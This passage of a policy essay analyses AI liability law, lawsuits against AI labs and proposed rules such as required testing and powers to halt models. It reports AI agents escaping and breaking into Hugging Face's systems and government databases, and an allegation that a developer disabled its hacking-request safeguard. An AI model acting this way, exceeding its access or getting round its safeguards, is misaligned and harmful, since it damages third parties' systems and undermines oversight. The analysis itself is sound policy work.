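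This weakens the simplest version of the claim that the warnings are a tactic, that executives invent dangers because they have nothing to lose by it. A company that warned of a danger it didn't believe in would be creating evidence that could be used against it in future lawsuits. Amodei has warned of catastrophe while also asking legislators to leave tort liability alone, which would be an odd choice if his warnings were meant to help him escape it.

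A cynical executive could still decide that the publicity was worth the lawsuits, because the legal cost may be smaller than the commercial benefit. Suppose a warning raised the hospitals' chance of winning their $1.2 billion claim from 50 to 70 percent. That would add $240 million to the developer's expected damages if the attack happened, and much less if we allow for the chance that it never would. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports an expected value for Anthropic of more than $1 trillion. If the warnings raised that value by even a tenth of a percent, the company would gain $1 billion. Punitive damages or repeated accidents could reverse the result, and nobody has shown that warnings raise the share price.

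### How candor creates a reason to want relief

The more openly a company has warned about a danger, the more it has to gain from protection against legal claims. Anthropic told investors that it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Such a company would have good reason to want a cap on damages, even if its warnings were all sincere and it never asked for a cap.

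A company that warns of AI catastrophe might benefit less from a recklessness standard, such as the one in SB 3444, because its warnings would help victims prove it knew the risk. Immunity would suit it better. The Hawley-Murphy bill would make its position worse, because a company that had publicly described swarms of hacking agents could hardly deny that it had reason to know its own agent could hack.

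A company can also protect itself by saying less. VandeHei and Allen expect companies' lawyers to push for less candor. Ramakrishnan is more worried about testing, because a company that investigates a danger creates records that plaintiffs can use to prove causation and knowledge. Fear of bad publicity already discourages such research, and fear of lawsuits discourages it further. Discouraging it is especially harmful in AI, where outsiders depend on the companies to discover dangers that nobody yet understands.

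This is a better argument for relief than most that companies have made, but it supports only narrow relief. Under a rule like the one for labeled disclosures in the 1998 Y2K law, the hospitals couldn't use the developer's published warning to prove the danger, but they could still sue and demand the developer's internal test results. Congress would have to define a disclosure carefully, or companies would label their embarrassing documents as disclosures. Developers would also still be reluctant to test, because plaintiffs could still get the results. Protecting the results as well would encourage more research, but it would take away some of the best evidence that a developer had been careless.

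## The case for enforcing existing law first

Lina Khan thinks governments should use the laws they already have before they give AI companies relief from any of them. She also wants new rules, so "first" in this section's title means before relief, not before legislation.

### Khan's argument

Khan made this argument long before Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," she said at an event in April 2023, when she was running the FTC (O'Brien, 2023, *FTC Chair Lina Khan says she will ‘not hesitate to crack down’*). Officials responsible for employment discrimination, consumer finance and civil rights joined her, and they were worried about biased hiring and lending software, scams, and big companies crushing new ones. That November she told a Stanford audience that the agency would not accept claims of innovation as "cover for lawbreaking"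 (SIEPR, *FTC's Lina Khan warns Big Tech over AI*). She was then answering companies that presented AI as too promising to hold back, and in 2026 she gave much the same answer to companies that called it dangerous.

Khan's post of September 13, 2026 went further than the earlier statements on personal responsibility. The Tribune reports that she recalled how the FTC under her had acted against companies with poor data security and had held chief executives liable when they were personally at fault. In one case from that period, the agency accused the alcohol delivery company Drizly and its chief executive of ignoring known security problems before a hacker took data on about 2.5 million people. The FTC's order required him to set up a security program at any company he later ran that held many people's data. Khan thinks AI executives are in a similar position. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair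 Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she contrasts their talk of agents "going rogue" with reports that the companies were "very much on notice" that this could happen.

*A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) connects Khan's post with *FTC v. R.F. Keppel & Bro.*, a 1934 Supreme Court decision against races to the bottom. A candy maker had hidden pennies in some of the packages it sold to children, and competitors who disapproved had to copy the trick or lose customers. The Court let the FTC ban it as an unfair method of competition. AI labs say that they, too, are afraid to be careful alone. If the FTC could order each of them to stop the same careless practice, they would not need an agreement or an antitrust waiver. But the candy case concerned one sales trick that amounted to gambling by children. "Developing AI too fast" is much vaguer, so the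 FTC would have to name a specific practice, such as testing hacking agents in an insecure environment.

Khan's main historical evidence is social media. About a decade ago, she told ABC, the big platforms also suggested that existing law no longer fitted their technology and offered to police themselves. In her essay, Khan says Meta began a series of self-governance projects around 2018, mainly, she thinks, to keep the government away. Jury trials have since revealed, she writes, that Meta was concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. She therefore expects nothing from the voluntary accord AI companies signed at the White House in September, and called it "laughably toothless" in her interview with WBOI.

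This history is good evidence against self-policing. It is also a warning about relief from existing law, because the platforms had immunity under Section 230. But it also counts against relying on existing law alone, because the trials came almost ten years after Meta's projects began, when many of the teenagers had grown up. Courts can deal with a harm that builds up over years, but with a delay like that they would be useless against a botnet that takes over the internet in a week.

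Khan seems to accept this, since she asks Congress to pass new laws. She suggests mandatory testing of advanced systems, breaking up the largest AI companies, and independent supervision like that of banks, where government examiners work inside the institutions to monitor risk before anything fails.

### What the cases have achieved so far

The cases below mostly concern individuals whom chatbots allegedly harmed. The suit over Hugging Face is the exception. The public authorities have also widened their inquiries and demands to include AI agents and future models.

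| Case | Law used | Harm alleged | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, October 2024 | Product liability, negligence, consumer protection | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Most claims survived in May 2025; settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI*, August 2025 | Product liability, negligence, California unfair competition | Suicide of a 16-year-old | OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025 |
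| Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, June 2026 | Consumer protection, public nuisance, duty of care | Deception about safety, self-harm, help to school shooters | Request to restrict new models pending in mid-November |
| Eight other states' suits against OpenAI, October 2026 | Consumer protection | Coaching users to harm themselves or others | Newly filed |
| FTC inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others, summer 2026 | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Risks to consumers, including from AI agents | Subpoenas in October |
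| Suit by a legal nonprofit against OpenAI, September 2026 | California unfair competition, resting on a computer crime law | Break-in at Hugging Face | Newly filed; OpenAI calls it meritless |

Megan Garcia's lawyers describe hers as the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company. According to Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety*, she also sued the company's two founders and Google. A federal judge in Florida ruled that the app could be a product for the purposes of Garcia's complaints about its design, but not those about the ideas it expressed. The judge also said she was not prepared, at such an early stage, to accept the companies' argument that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech. The companies then settled with Garcia and several other families. No jury decided whether the design was defective, no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and judges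 elsewhere are free to disagree with it.

The main dispute in *Raine*, the case with the doubled claims described earlier, is over causation. OpenAI replied that the teenager had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. Seven more product liability suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, thought the suits might become a mass tort, in which courts handle many similar injury claims together. That would put more pressure on OpenAI than a single family can, but it would also give the company more reason to settle before a court rules on the legal questions.

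Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The state has asked the court to declare OpenAI's marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance, as EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* explains. In September it also asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. When an interviewer worried that courts are slow, Khan said this request might bring answers sooner. The request was still pending about two months later, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

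After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models. The pause can't be attributed to the lawsuit alone, because the public had just learned that OpenAI's models had been interfering with US government websites.

Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the eight other states sued in October under consumer-protection law. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Proving that ChatGPT encouraged a teenager to hurt herself would give the states a strong case for changing how it talks to teenagers, but it would hardly support the order, because it would show very little about whether OpenAI's next model can safely help to build its successor.

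The FTC is better placed to investigate frontier models because it can demand a company's internal records before anyone has proved an injury. It opened its inquiry in the summer of 2026 but did not confirm it until September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. According to The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, the subpoenas cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and the agency also plans to question senior executives under oath. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that by the start of October the agency had not said whether it had found a violation.

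The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5. Its usual remedy is an order, often lasting 20 years, and it can seek fines if the company breaks that order. This works tolerably well for most consumer harms, but if a first violation could cause a catastrophe, fines for a later one may come too late.

### The suit over Hugging Face

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July looks like an easy case for existing law, since a human who did the same thing would probably be facing prosecution. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, the lawsuit describes about 700 agents that stole credentials, uploaded malicious files and got into parts of the company's production systems. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, didn't sue. Khan had predicted this two weeks before the safety group filed its lawsuit. She pointed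 out that Nvidia was buying Hugging Face and had a strong interest in OpenAI continuing at full speed, as Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) reports.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's anti-hacking law over the Hugging Face hack. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, says in California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) that he decided "somebody" had to sue. LASST says that, as far as it knows, no one's AI agents have hacked it. It wants a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers and make the company change how it develops them.

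The California computer crime law that LASST relies on applies to someone who "knowingly and without permission" gains access to a computer or causes someone else to. OpenAI will presumably say it didn't know its agents had escaped. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST answers with California's law against blaming the AI, which began as Krell's AB 316. That law rules out one excuse, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

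Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* describes LASST's best evidence, its claim that OpenAI switched off the software that blocks dangerous hacking requests and then failed to supervise the agents. If this is true, OpenAI was careless and perhaps reckless. But that doesn't necessarily mean it broke in "knowingly", and the law's drafters were thinking of human hackers. As a fallback, LASST argues under California's Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI unfairly makes others bear the harm of its unsafe decisions.

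Criminal charges would face the same difficulty. Juliette Kayyem, a homeland security expert at Harvard, called holding the companies accountable "pretty basic criminal law", according to Common Dreams. But hacking crimes usually require intent, and an escape that embarrassed the company, and that the company itself disclosed, does not look intentional.

### The suit to stop the next models

The clearest attempt to apply existing law to catastrophic risk began on November 12, when four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. According to Nagle, in *Just the Docs*, they want immediate orders barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, and from letting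 AI direct AI research autonomously.

The plaintiffs make a single claim, under the Unfair Competition Law. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms health or interferes with the use of property across a community. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that they accuse the companies of violating three public policies: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing businesses from causing nuisances, and protecting computers from unauthorized access. They probably chose these policies because of the case law. California courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair, but many want the plaintiff to tie it to a policy already in a statute.

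Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, says the suit asks the court "to apply existing law" (quoted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*). That is true of the laws on nuisance and computer access. But the policy on frontier AI presumably comes from SB 53, California's 2025 disclosure law, and the plaintiffs also cite the statute that bars companies from blaming the AI. The plaintiffs are therefore using two AI-specific laws to strengthen a claim under more general ones.

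The nuisance theory has some support. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld much of a judgment against three paint companies because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was poisonous. Executives' warnings about AI would help prove the same sort of knowledge. But the paint case concerned lead that was already in people's homes, while the AI catastrophe that executives warn about has not happened.

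In a different AI lawsuit, the plaintiff sued over sexualized pictures that a chatbot had made of her. MS NOW's column on the case, *Elon Musk’s ex Ashley St. Clair is using ancient legal arguments*, argues that nuisance law fits badly with a technology that creates expression. That objection is much weaker when the alleged nuisance is a swarm of agents breaking into computers, because breaking into computers is not expression.

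Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed the suit for the nonprofits, overstates his case when he says that selling a product known to be unsafe "in any respect" is "patently illegal". Kitchen knives are known to cause injuries, and selling them is legal. Nuisance law requires the interference to be substantial and unreasonable, so the judge would have to weigh AI's benefits as well as the harm it might do.

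#### Standing

Kang (2026) asked in September whether anyone can sue over an existential threat before the disaster happens. In federal court, advocacy groups would probably fail. The US Supreme Court held in 2024, in a case about an abortion drug, that an organization can't gain standing (the right to bring a particular lawsuit) by spending money to oppose the defendant's actions.

Suing is easier in California's courts, though since voters narrowed the Unfair Competition Law in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that a medical association could meet this test with the staff time it had spent countering an insurer's policy, provided it was not just preparing to sue. The four nonprofits say threats from the companies' models forced them to divert resources from other planned work, according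 to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. LASST makes a similar claim about the time it spent explaining the Hugging Face attack to regulators and the public.

The companies will answer that these groups explain the dangers of technology anyway. This is a reasonable point against LASST in particular, which exists to make technology safer. A children's safety group that dropped another project to deal with AI agents would have a better claim. California's attorney general could avoid the argument, because the statute lets public prosecutors sue without having lost anything.

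#### Causation

The plaintiffs also have to connect each company with the harm. They cite agents that got into a government health database and state vote-count data, but an attack by one company's agents is weak evidence of what another company's will do. The executives' warnings are limited in the same way. Amodei's are useful against Anthropic and Musk's against SpaceX, but Amodei's can't fairly be treated as an admission by Meta. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August that AI would benefit humanity, and he objected to the idea that it is so dangerous that only extreme concentration of power is safe.

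Catastrophe is harder to prove than hacking because it hasn't happened. The Unfair Competition Law lets a judge stop a company that only "proposes" to act unlawfully, so the plaintiffs don't have to wait for a catastrophe. But judges normally want more than fear of harm. The nearest precedent may be *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), in which the Illinois Supreme Court closed a chemical waste site before it had poisoned anyone. Experts had testified that the chemicals could escape through the soil, and the court thought harm highly probable. One judge added that a lower probability should be enough if the harm would be severe. That reasoning would greatly help the nonprofits, though a California court doesn't have to follow it.

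Even under the more lenient test, the judge would need to know how much danger the next models from these five companies add, and how much of it would remain if they stopped and others didn't. The executives' estimates are too broad to show this. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, but that number covers every developer in every country for as long as the technology exists. The evidence from computer break-ins is less dramatic but far more useful, because those attacks have happened several times and the companies have admitted many of them.

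#### Remedy

If the nonprofits prove their case, the judge would have to define "more capable". A new model might be better than the old one at designing proteins but worse at hacking, and a smaller, cheaper model might do more damage because a company can run more copies of it. Someone would also have to check what happens inside five companies' data centers. A court can appoint an expert, but it has no inspectors of its own. Phil Aroneanu, who heads the Irreplaceable Education Fund, has said that a suspension would need government inspections and the authority to halt prohibited work, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*. He wants Congress to freeze development, and the groups also call for federal safety standards and strict liability.

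The order would leave today's models running, so a judge who granted it would not cut off hospitals and power companies that depend on them. But it would also do nothing about the models whose attacks supply most of the evidence. LASST's narrower request, to keep agents out of other people's systems, fits the proven harm better.

The bond requirement is another obstacle for private plaintiffs. In California, a plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction, which applies until the trial, normally has to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be a mistake. If a six-month delay would cost a company $2 billion, a nonprofit couldn't afford a bond anywhere near that sum. A judge can waive the bond for a plaintiff too poor to get one, but might hesitate with so much at stake. The state doesn't have to post a bond.

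The companies will probably also argue that a judge shouldn't decide the question. California courts can decline to hear an unfair competition case that would require them to set complex economic policy, and the state's legislature has already considered frontier AI and chosen to require disclosure rather than impose a freeze. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company proved it safe. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the plaintiff's Scientific American article, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

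A complete freeze therefore seems unlikely, and a narrower order is more plausible. If a company's agents have escaped, for example, a judge could require it to test them only in isolated systems and to report any further escape to the court. That would be a precaution against catastrophe, but a judge could impose it only on companies with a record of accidents.

### Deregulators who want the same laws enforced

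People who oppose most new AI rules also praise existing law. In August 2024 a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047, Wiener's bill on catastrophic risk. He objected that its thresholds were arbitrary and would burden start-ups. Five months later, Perault argued for regulating use rather than development.

In its final form, SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, which is roughly what negligence law already requires. If existing law is as good as a16z says, the firm had little reason to fear that duty and should have objected instead to the bill's paperwork, audits and penalties.

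The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has published a more consistent version of this argument by Lyons, whose objection to special liability rules for AI is discussed above. If the law should treat the same conduct alike whether or not it involves AI, legislators have no reason to create either a special penalty or a special shield for AI. By this reasoning, a free-market critic should have opposed SB 3444 as firmly as Khan would.

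In September 2025 Gail Slater, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that antitrust enforcement suits an emerging field like AI better than early regulation, which can hurt young industries (Vasant, 2025, *US DOJ's Slater warns against regulating AI, says antitrust is better tool*). Two months later the FTC lost its 2020 lawsuit accusing Meta of a monopoly over personal social networking. Meta's apps had changed by 2025, and the judge found that they competed with TikTok and YouTube. Batt and Dinçer report that many observers saw a basic mismatch between the speed of antitrust cases and the speed of technology. A market that changes within five years is a good reason to avoid hasty rules, as Slater says, but it is an equally good reason not to expect a lawsuit to be decided in time.

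Khan and the deregulators would disagree most sharply if the nonprofits lost. If the San Francisco judge ruled that only a legislature can decide whether to halt frontier AI, Khan would take that as another reason for Congress to act, and she already has a list of rules to propose. Deregulators would have to admit that existing law had left the question open, or argue that nobody should answer it. A company that had told the judge the danger was a matter for Congress couldn't fairly tell Congress afterward that the courts can handle it.

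### Who would do the enforcing

An obvious objection to Khan is that laws work only if officials enforce them, and she provides much of the evidence that they may not. In her essay she writes that the Trump administration has stopped enforcing laws against wealthy interests and that judges have been lenient with corporate lawbreakers. She told ABC that people should take the FTC's investigation "with a huge grain of salt", because Ferguson, its chairman, has said that the president decides what the agency does. Ferguson also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulating it.

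If she is right, arguing for enforcement first could lead to very little being done. But the FTC has done more than she expected. It issued its subpoenas ten days after her remark, and Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable if an agent they instruct to hack in a test causes harm outside the test. It is not yet clear whether he intends to bring a case.

The better reply is that no single agency controls most of these laws. Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI while a Republican president was promoting the industry. State attorneys general don't need federal permission to enforce their own consumer-protection laws, and the families in the chatbot cases didn't need anyone's permission to sue. Khan now puts more hope in the states and in congressional investigations than in her old agency.

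Private victims aren't a dependable substitute for public enforcement. Hugging Face had the strongest claim of anyone and declined to bring it, while Garcia, who did sue, settled. Both decisions may have been sensible, but they left the law undecided for everyone else. A state can refuse a settlement that hides what happened, can sue without proving its own loss and doesn't have to post a bond. State suits therefore matter most for catastrophic risk, and they need lawyers and technical experts who can read a lab's test records. Khan's allies could support Perault's proposal to pay for such expertise, whatever they think of his views on legislation.

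New rules could also go unenforced. An administration that ignores section 5 could also ignore a federal licensing law, and only state officials can enforce Illinois's audit requirement. Legislators can guard against this, under old laws or new ones, by giving several independent authorities the power to act, so that a company has to worry about all of them.

Enforcement also produces information that legislators need to judge a request for relief. Companies seeking a liability shield say that lawsuits threaten useful work. Nobody can assess that claim until the first cases are decided, and a shield would end many of them before anyone saw the evidence. If files subpoenaed by the FTC show that the labs tested their agents carefully and were unlucky, the case for some protection will be stronger.

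## The case for new rules written for AI

Courts mostly act after an accident, whereas legislators can require precautions before one. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell worked out when each approach does better by comparing them on four points: whether companies or officials know more about the danger, whether a company that causes harm can pay for it, whether victims will actually sue, and how much each system costs to run. Frontier AI can cause both ordinary accidents and serious harm to health and the environment. Shavell thought society was fairly sensible to leave most ordinary accidents to lawsuits and to regulate the serious hazards.

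### Who knows the danger

Lawsuits have an advantage when companies understand their own risks better than officials do. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), explains that a regulator who can't tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous ones. A company that expects to pay for its accidents can choose precautions that suit its own risks.

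AI labs know more than officials about their own models, but there are so few labs that an agency could examine each one separately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five and suggests that the government could assess them faster than a new industry of private assessors could. Officials may also know things that a lab doesn't, such as which foreign spies are trying to steal its model or what went wrong at a competitor. Nobody knows what an untested model can do, which is a reason to require tests.

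### Whether the company can pay

Damages deter a company only up to the value of what it owns, a limit Shavell (1986) expressed mathematically in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

In his model, society wants to minimize x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm. A company facing strict liability minimizes x + p(x)·min(h, y), where y is its assets. The two goals diverge once h is larger than y.

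Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion in damage, the developer has $20 billion, and a $100 million precaution would cut the chance of the catastrophe from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent.

| | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Developer's payments under strict liability | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
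| Developer's payments under negligence | $20 million | Nothing | $20 million |

Negligence gives the developer a somewhat stronger incentive, because a company that takes reasonable care escapes liability. But even $20 million is far less than the precaution costs. A developer that cared only about money would skip the precaution, even though it is worth five times its cost to society as a whole. The developer also wouldn't choose to buy full insurance, because 98 percent of the premium would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear.

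This result depends heavily on the $20 billion figure. The precaution would pay for itself if the developer had $200 billion to lose under strict liability, or $100 billion under negligence. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a post on the conservative blog Hot Air, puts Anthropic's valuation when it went public at about $1.5 trillion. A catastrophe might wipe out much of that value, but the owners would still bear the loss, so they have a strong reason to prevent a trillion-dollar accident.

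The argument is stronger for less valuable labs, and for disasters whose harm would exceed even Anthropic's value. US agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so a pandemic that killed a million people would do over $10 trillion in harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit liability they consider enormous or indeterminate, so even a rich developer might not expect to pay for all the harm it caused.

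### Whether anyone will sue

Someone whose bank password is stolen with an AI tool may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. Victims of a larger attack would have the same trouble. Suppose those harmed in the trillion-dollar catastrophe had only a 50 percent chance of proving which model contributed to it. The precaution would then save the developer $5 million under strict liability instead of $10 million. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) notes that courts could correct for this by raising damages, so that a company that pays only half the time pays double. Raising damages wouldn't help, however, if the company couldn't pay even the original amount.

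Liability is also uncertain when a criminal misuses AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree about it, as they already do about whether a gun manufacturer is liable for a mass shooting. Some courts have refused to hold gun makers liable even for foreseeable crimes, partly because they thought liability would be bad for society. So the patients in the hospital attack might win in one state and lose in another.

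Some harms would leave nobody able to sue. Election interference may damage a whole country without injuring any one person in a way that tort law recognizes. After human extinction there would be no plaintiffs and no courts, so the threat of damages can't deter a company from risking it. A judge could still issue an order beforehand, but the nonprofits seeking one in California have to prove a danger whose worst harm hasn't happened yet.

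Shavell explains another gap in negligence law, which controls how carefully a company acts but rarely how much of a dangerous activity it undertakes. He mentions research and development as an example. A developer that takes reasonable care with every model doesn't pay for the accidents that happen anyway, so negligence law gives it no financial reason to build fewer models or to build them more slowly.

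### What each system costs

Lawsuits cost money only after something goes wrong, while inspectors draw salaries every year, which favors lawsuits when many companies each pose a small risk. But Shavell cites estimates that the legal and other costs of litigation average a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Regulating a handful of AI labs would also be cheap compared with the harm at stake. If an agency spent $300 million a year and each year secured one precaution like the one in the example, society would still gain a net $100 million a year.

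In Shavell's model, it is best to use lawsuits and regulation together when liability gives companies some incentive to be careful but not enough. A frontier developer with $20 billion could pay for all $1.2 billion of property damage in the hospital attack, but only 2% of the trillion-dollar loss. Tort law can therefore provide much of the incentive needed to prevent the smaller disaster, but little of what is needed to prevent the larger one.

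Regulators can also set a more lenient standard if fear of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to take more care than it requires. Developers who want light regulation therefore have a reason to leave tort law alone, because a legislature that weakened it would need stricter rules to get the same level of care.

### Stronger tort law

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a supporting role. Weil disagrees. He thinks the basic problem with frontier AI is that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost, and that liability addresses this directly. Ramakrishnan defends ordinary negligence law with more qualifications. It will govern most AI development as long as regulation remains "anemic".

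Some AI catastrophes could cause more damage than any company could pay for, a risk Weil calls uninsurable. He proposes charging developers for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it. AXRP's podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes the disasters he targets as "nearly catastrophic". Courts usually reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, but Weil would allow them without either.

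Suppose the developer in the example also faces a 10 percent chance of a smaller accident with the same cause, such as agents that escape and damage one company's servers, and the $100 million precaution halves both risks. The catastrophe would do $980 billion more damage than the developer could pay for, and a 0.1 percent chance of that comes to $980 million. To charge the developer that much on average, a court would have to award $9.8 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, which the developer could afford. The precaution would then save the developer $490 million in expected punitive damages plus the original $10 million, for a total of $500 million, equal to society's gain.

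The calculation works only if the court knows the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the true probability were 0.01 percent, the right award would be about $980 million. The Constitution also limits punitive damages, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If the smaller accident did $50 million in damage, an award of $9.8 billion would be 196 times that amount.

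Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil acknowledges this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. This is the right condition, but the jury would also have to estimate how much those precautions reduce that risk.

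Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a 2026 model bill for state legislatures, would declare the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. The act would apply to accidents that killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Each frontier developer that contributed to the model could owe the full damages, and could then seek a share from the others. Developers also couldn't use contracts to shift liability to their business customers.

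The hospital attack would qualify because of its property damage, although its 120 injuries would not be enough by themselves. The developer would probably argue that the intruder, not the model, caused the harm. The bill rules out the defense that a model acted autonomously, but it doesn't clearly address a human criminal's role. Strict liability solves the problem of proof, but a developer can't pay more than it has, so a company with $20 billion would still save only $10 million by taking the precaution.

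An article in Lawfare proposes making frontier AI companies jointly responsible for catastrophic damages that one of them couldn't cover. The idea comes from state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the policies of a failed competitor. Five companies with $20 billion each could together pay for a tenth of a trillion-dollar disaster. Like the nuclear industry's pool, this would give each company a reason to watch the others, but it would not cap the liability of the company at fault.

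### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

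New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar plans. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither law lets private citizens sue over a violation, but both leave negligence claims intact and can make them easier to prove. If a developer promised in its published plan to test its safeguards against intruders before release and then didn't, the patients in the hospital attack could use the plan to show what the company thought reasonable care required. State officials could also see the broken promise before anybody got hurt.

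Disclosure rules do little to constrain a company that discloses as little as it can. Thezvi doubts that a legislature could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game, and writes that even Anthropic prepared a safety document for SB 53 separate from the policy it actually uses. A $1 million penalty is also trivial for a lab worth hundreds of billions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its June proposals, Anthropic accepts that transparency is no longer sufficient.

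### Required tests and the power to stop a model

In a June 2026 essay also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why he had previously asked only for disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed useless paperwork while missing the real risks. He thought this had changed after the model Claude Mythos Preview showed how well AI could find weaknesses in software. He now wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

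Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, would require tests for biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. An agency could act if the tests were missing, the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict one already in use. The framework suggests that the agency might need a court's approval, as a safeguard against political abuse.

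The power to block a release matters more than the test. OpenAI's June blueprint would require developers to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, before release. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore do little to restrain developers.

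By November Amodei wanted rules that applied earlier in a model's development. In his second pacing essay, he asks for risk assessments before a company trains a frontier model or uses it internally, and for a power to block training as well as release. He also repeats his call for compulsory embedded evaluators. An agency such as CAISI would decide how capable a model could be before its developer needed better safeguards, and could block a model that exceeded that limit even if it posed no imminent danger. Under Anthropic's October draft bill, a model could be blocked only if the risk was imminent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

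The most novel proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Negligence law doesn't normally require a careful company to wait. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily, which gives some idea of how long the company thinks it can wait while its competitors don't.

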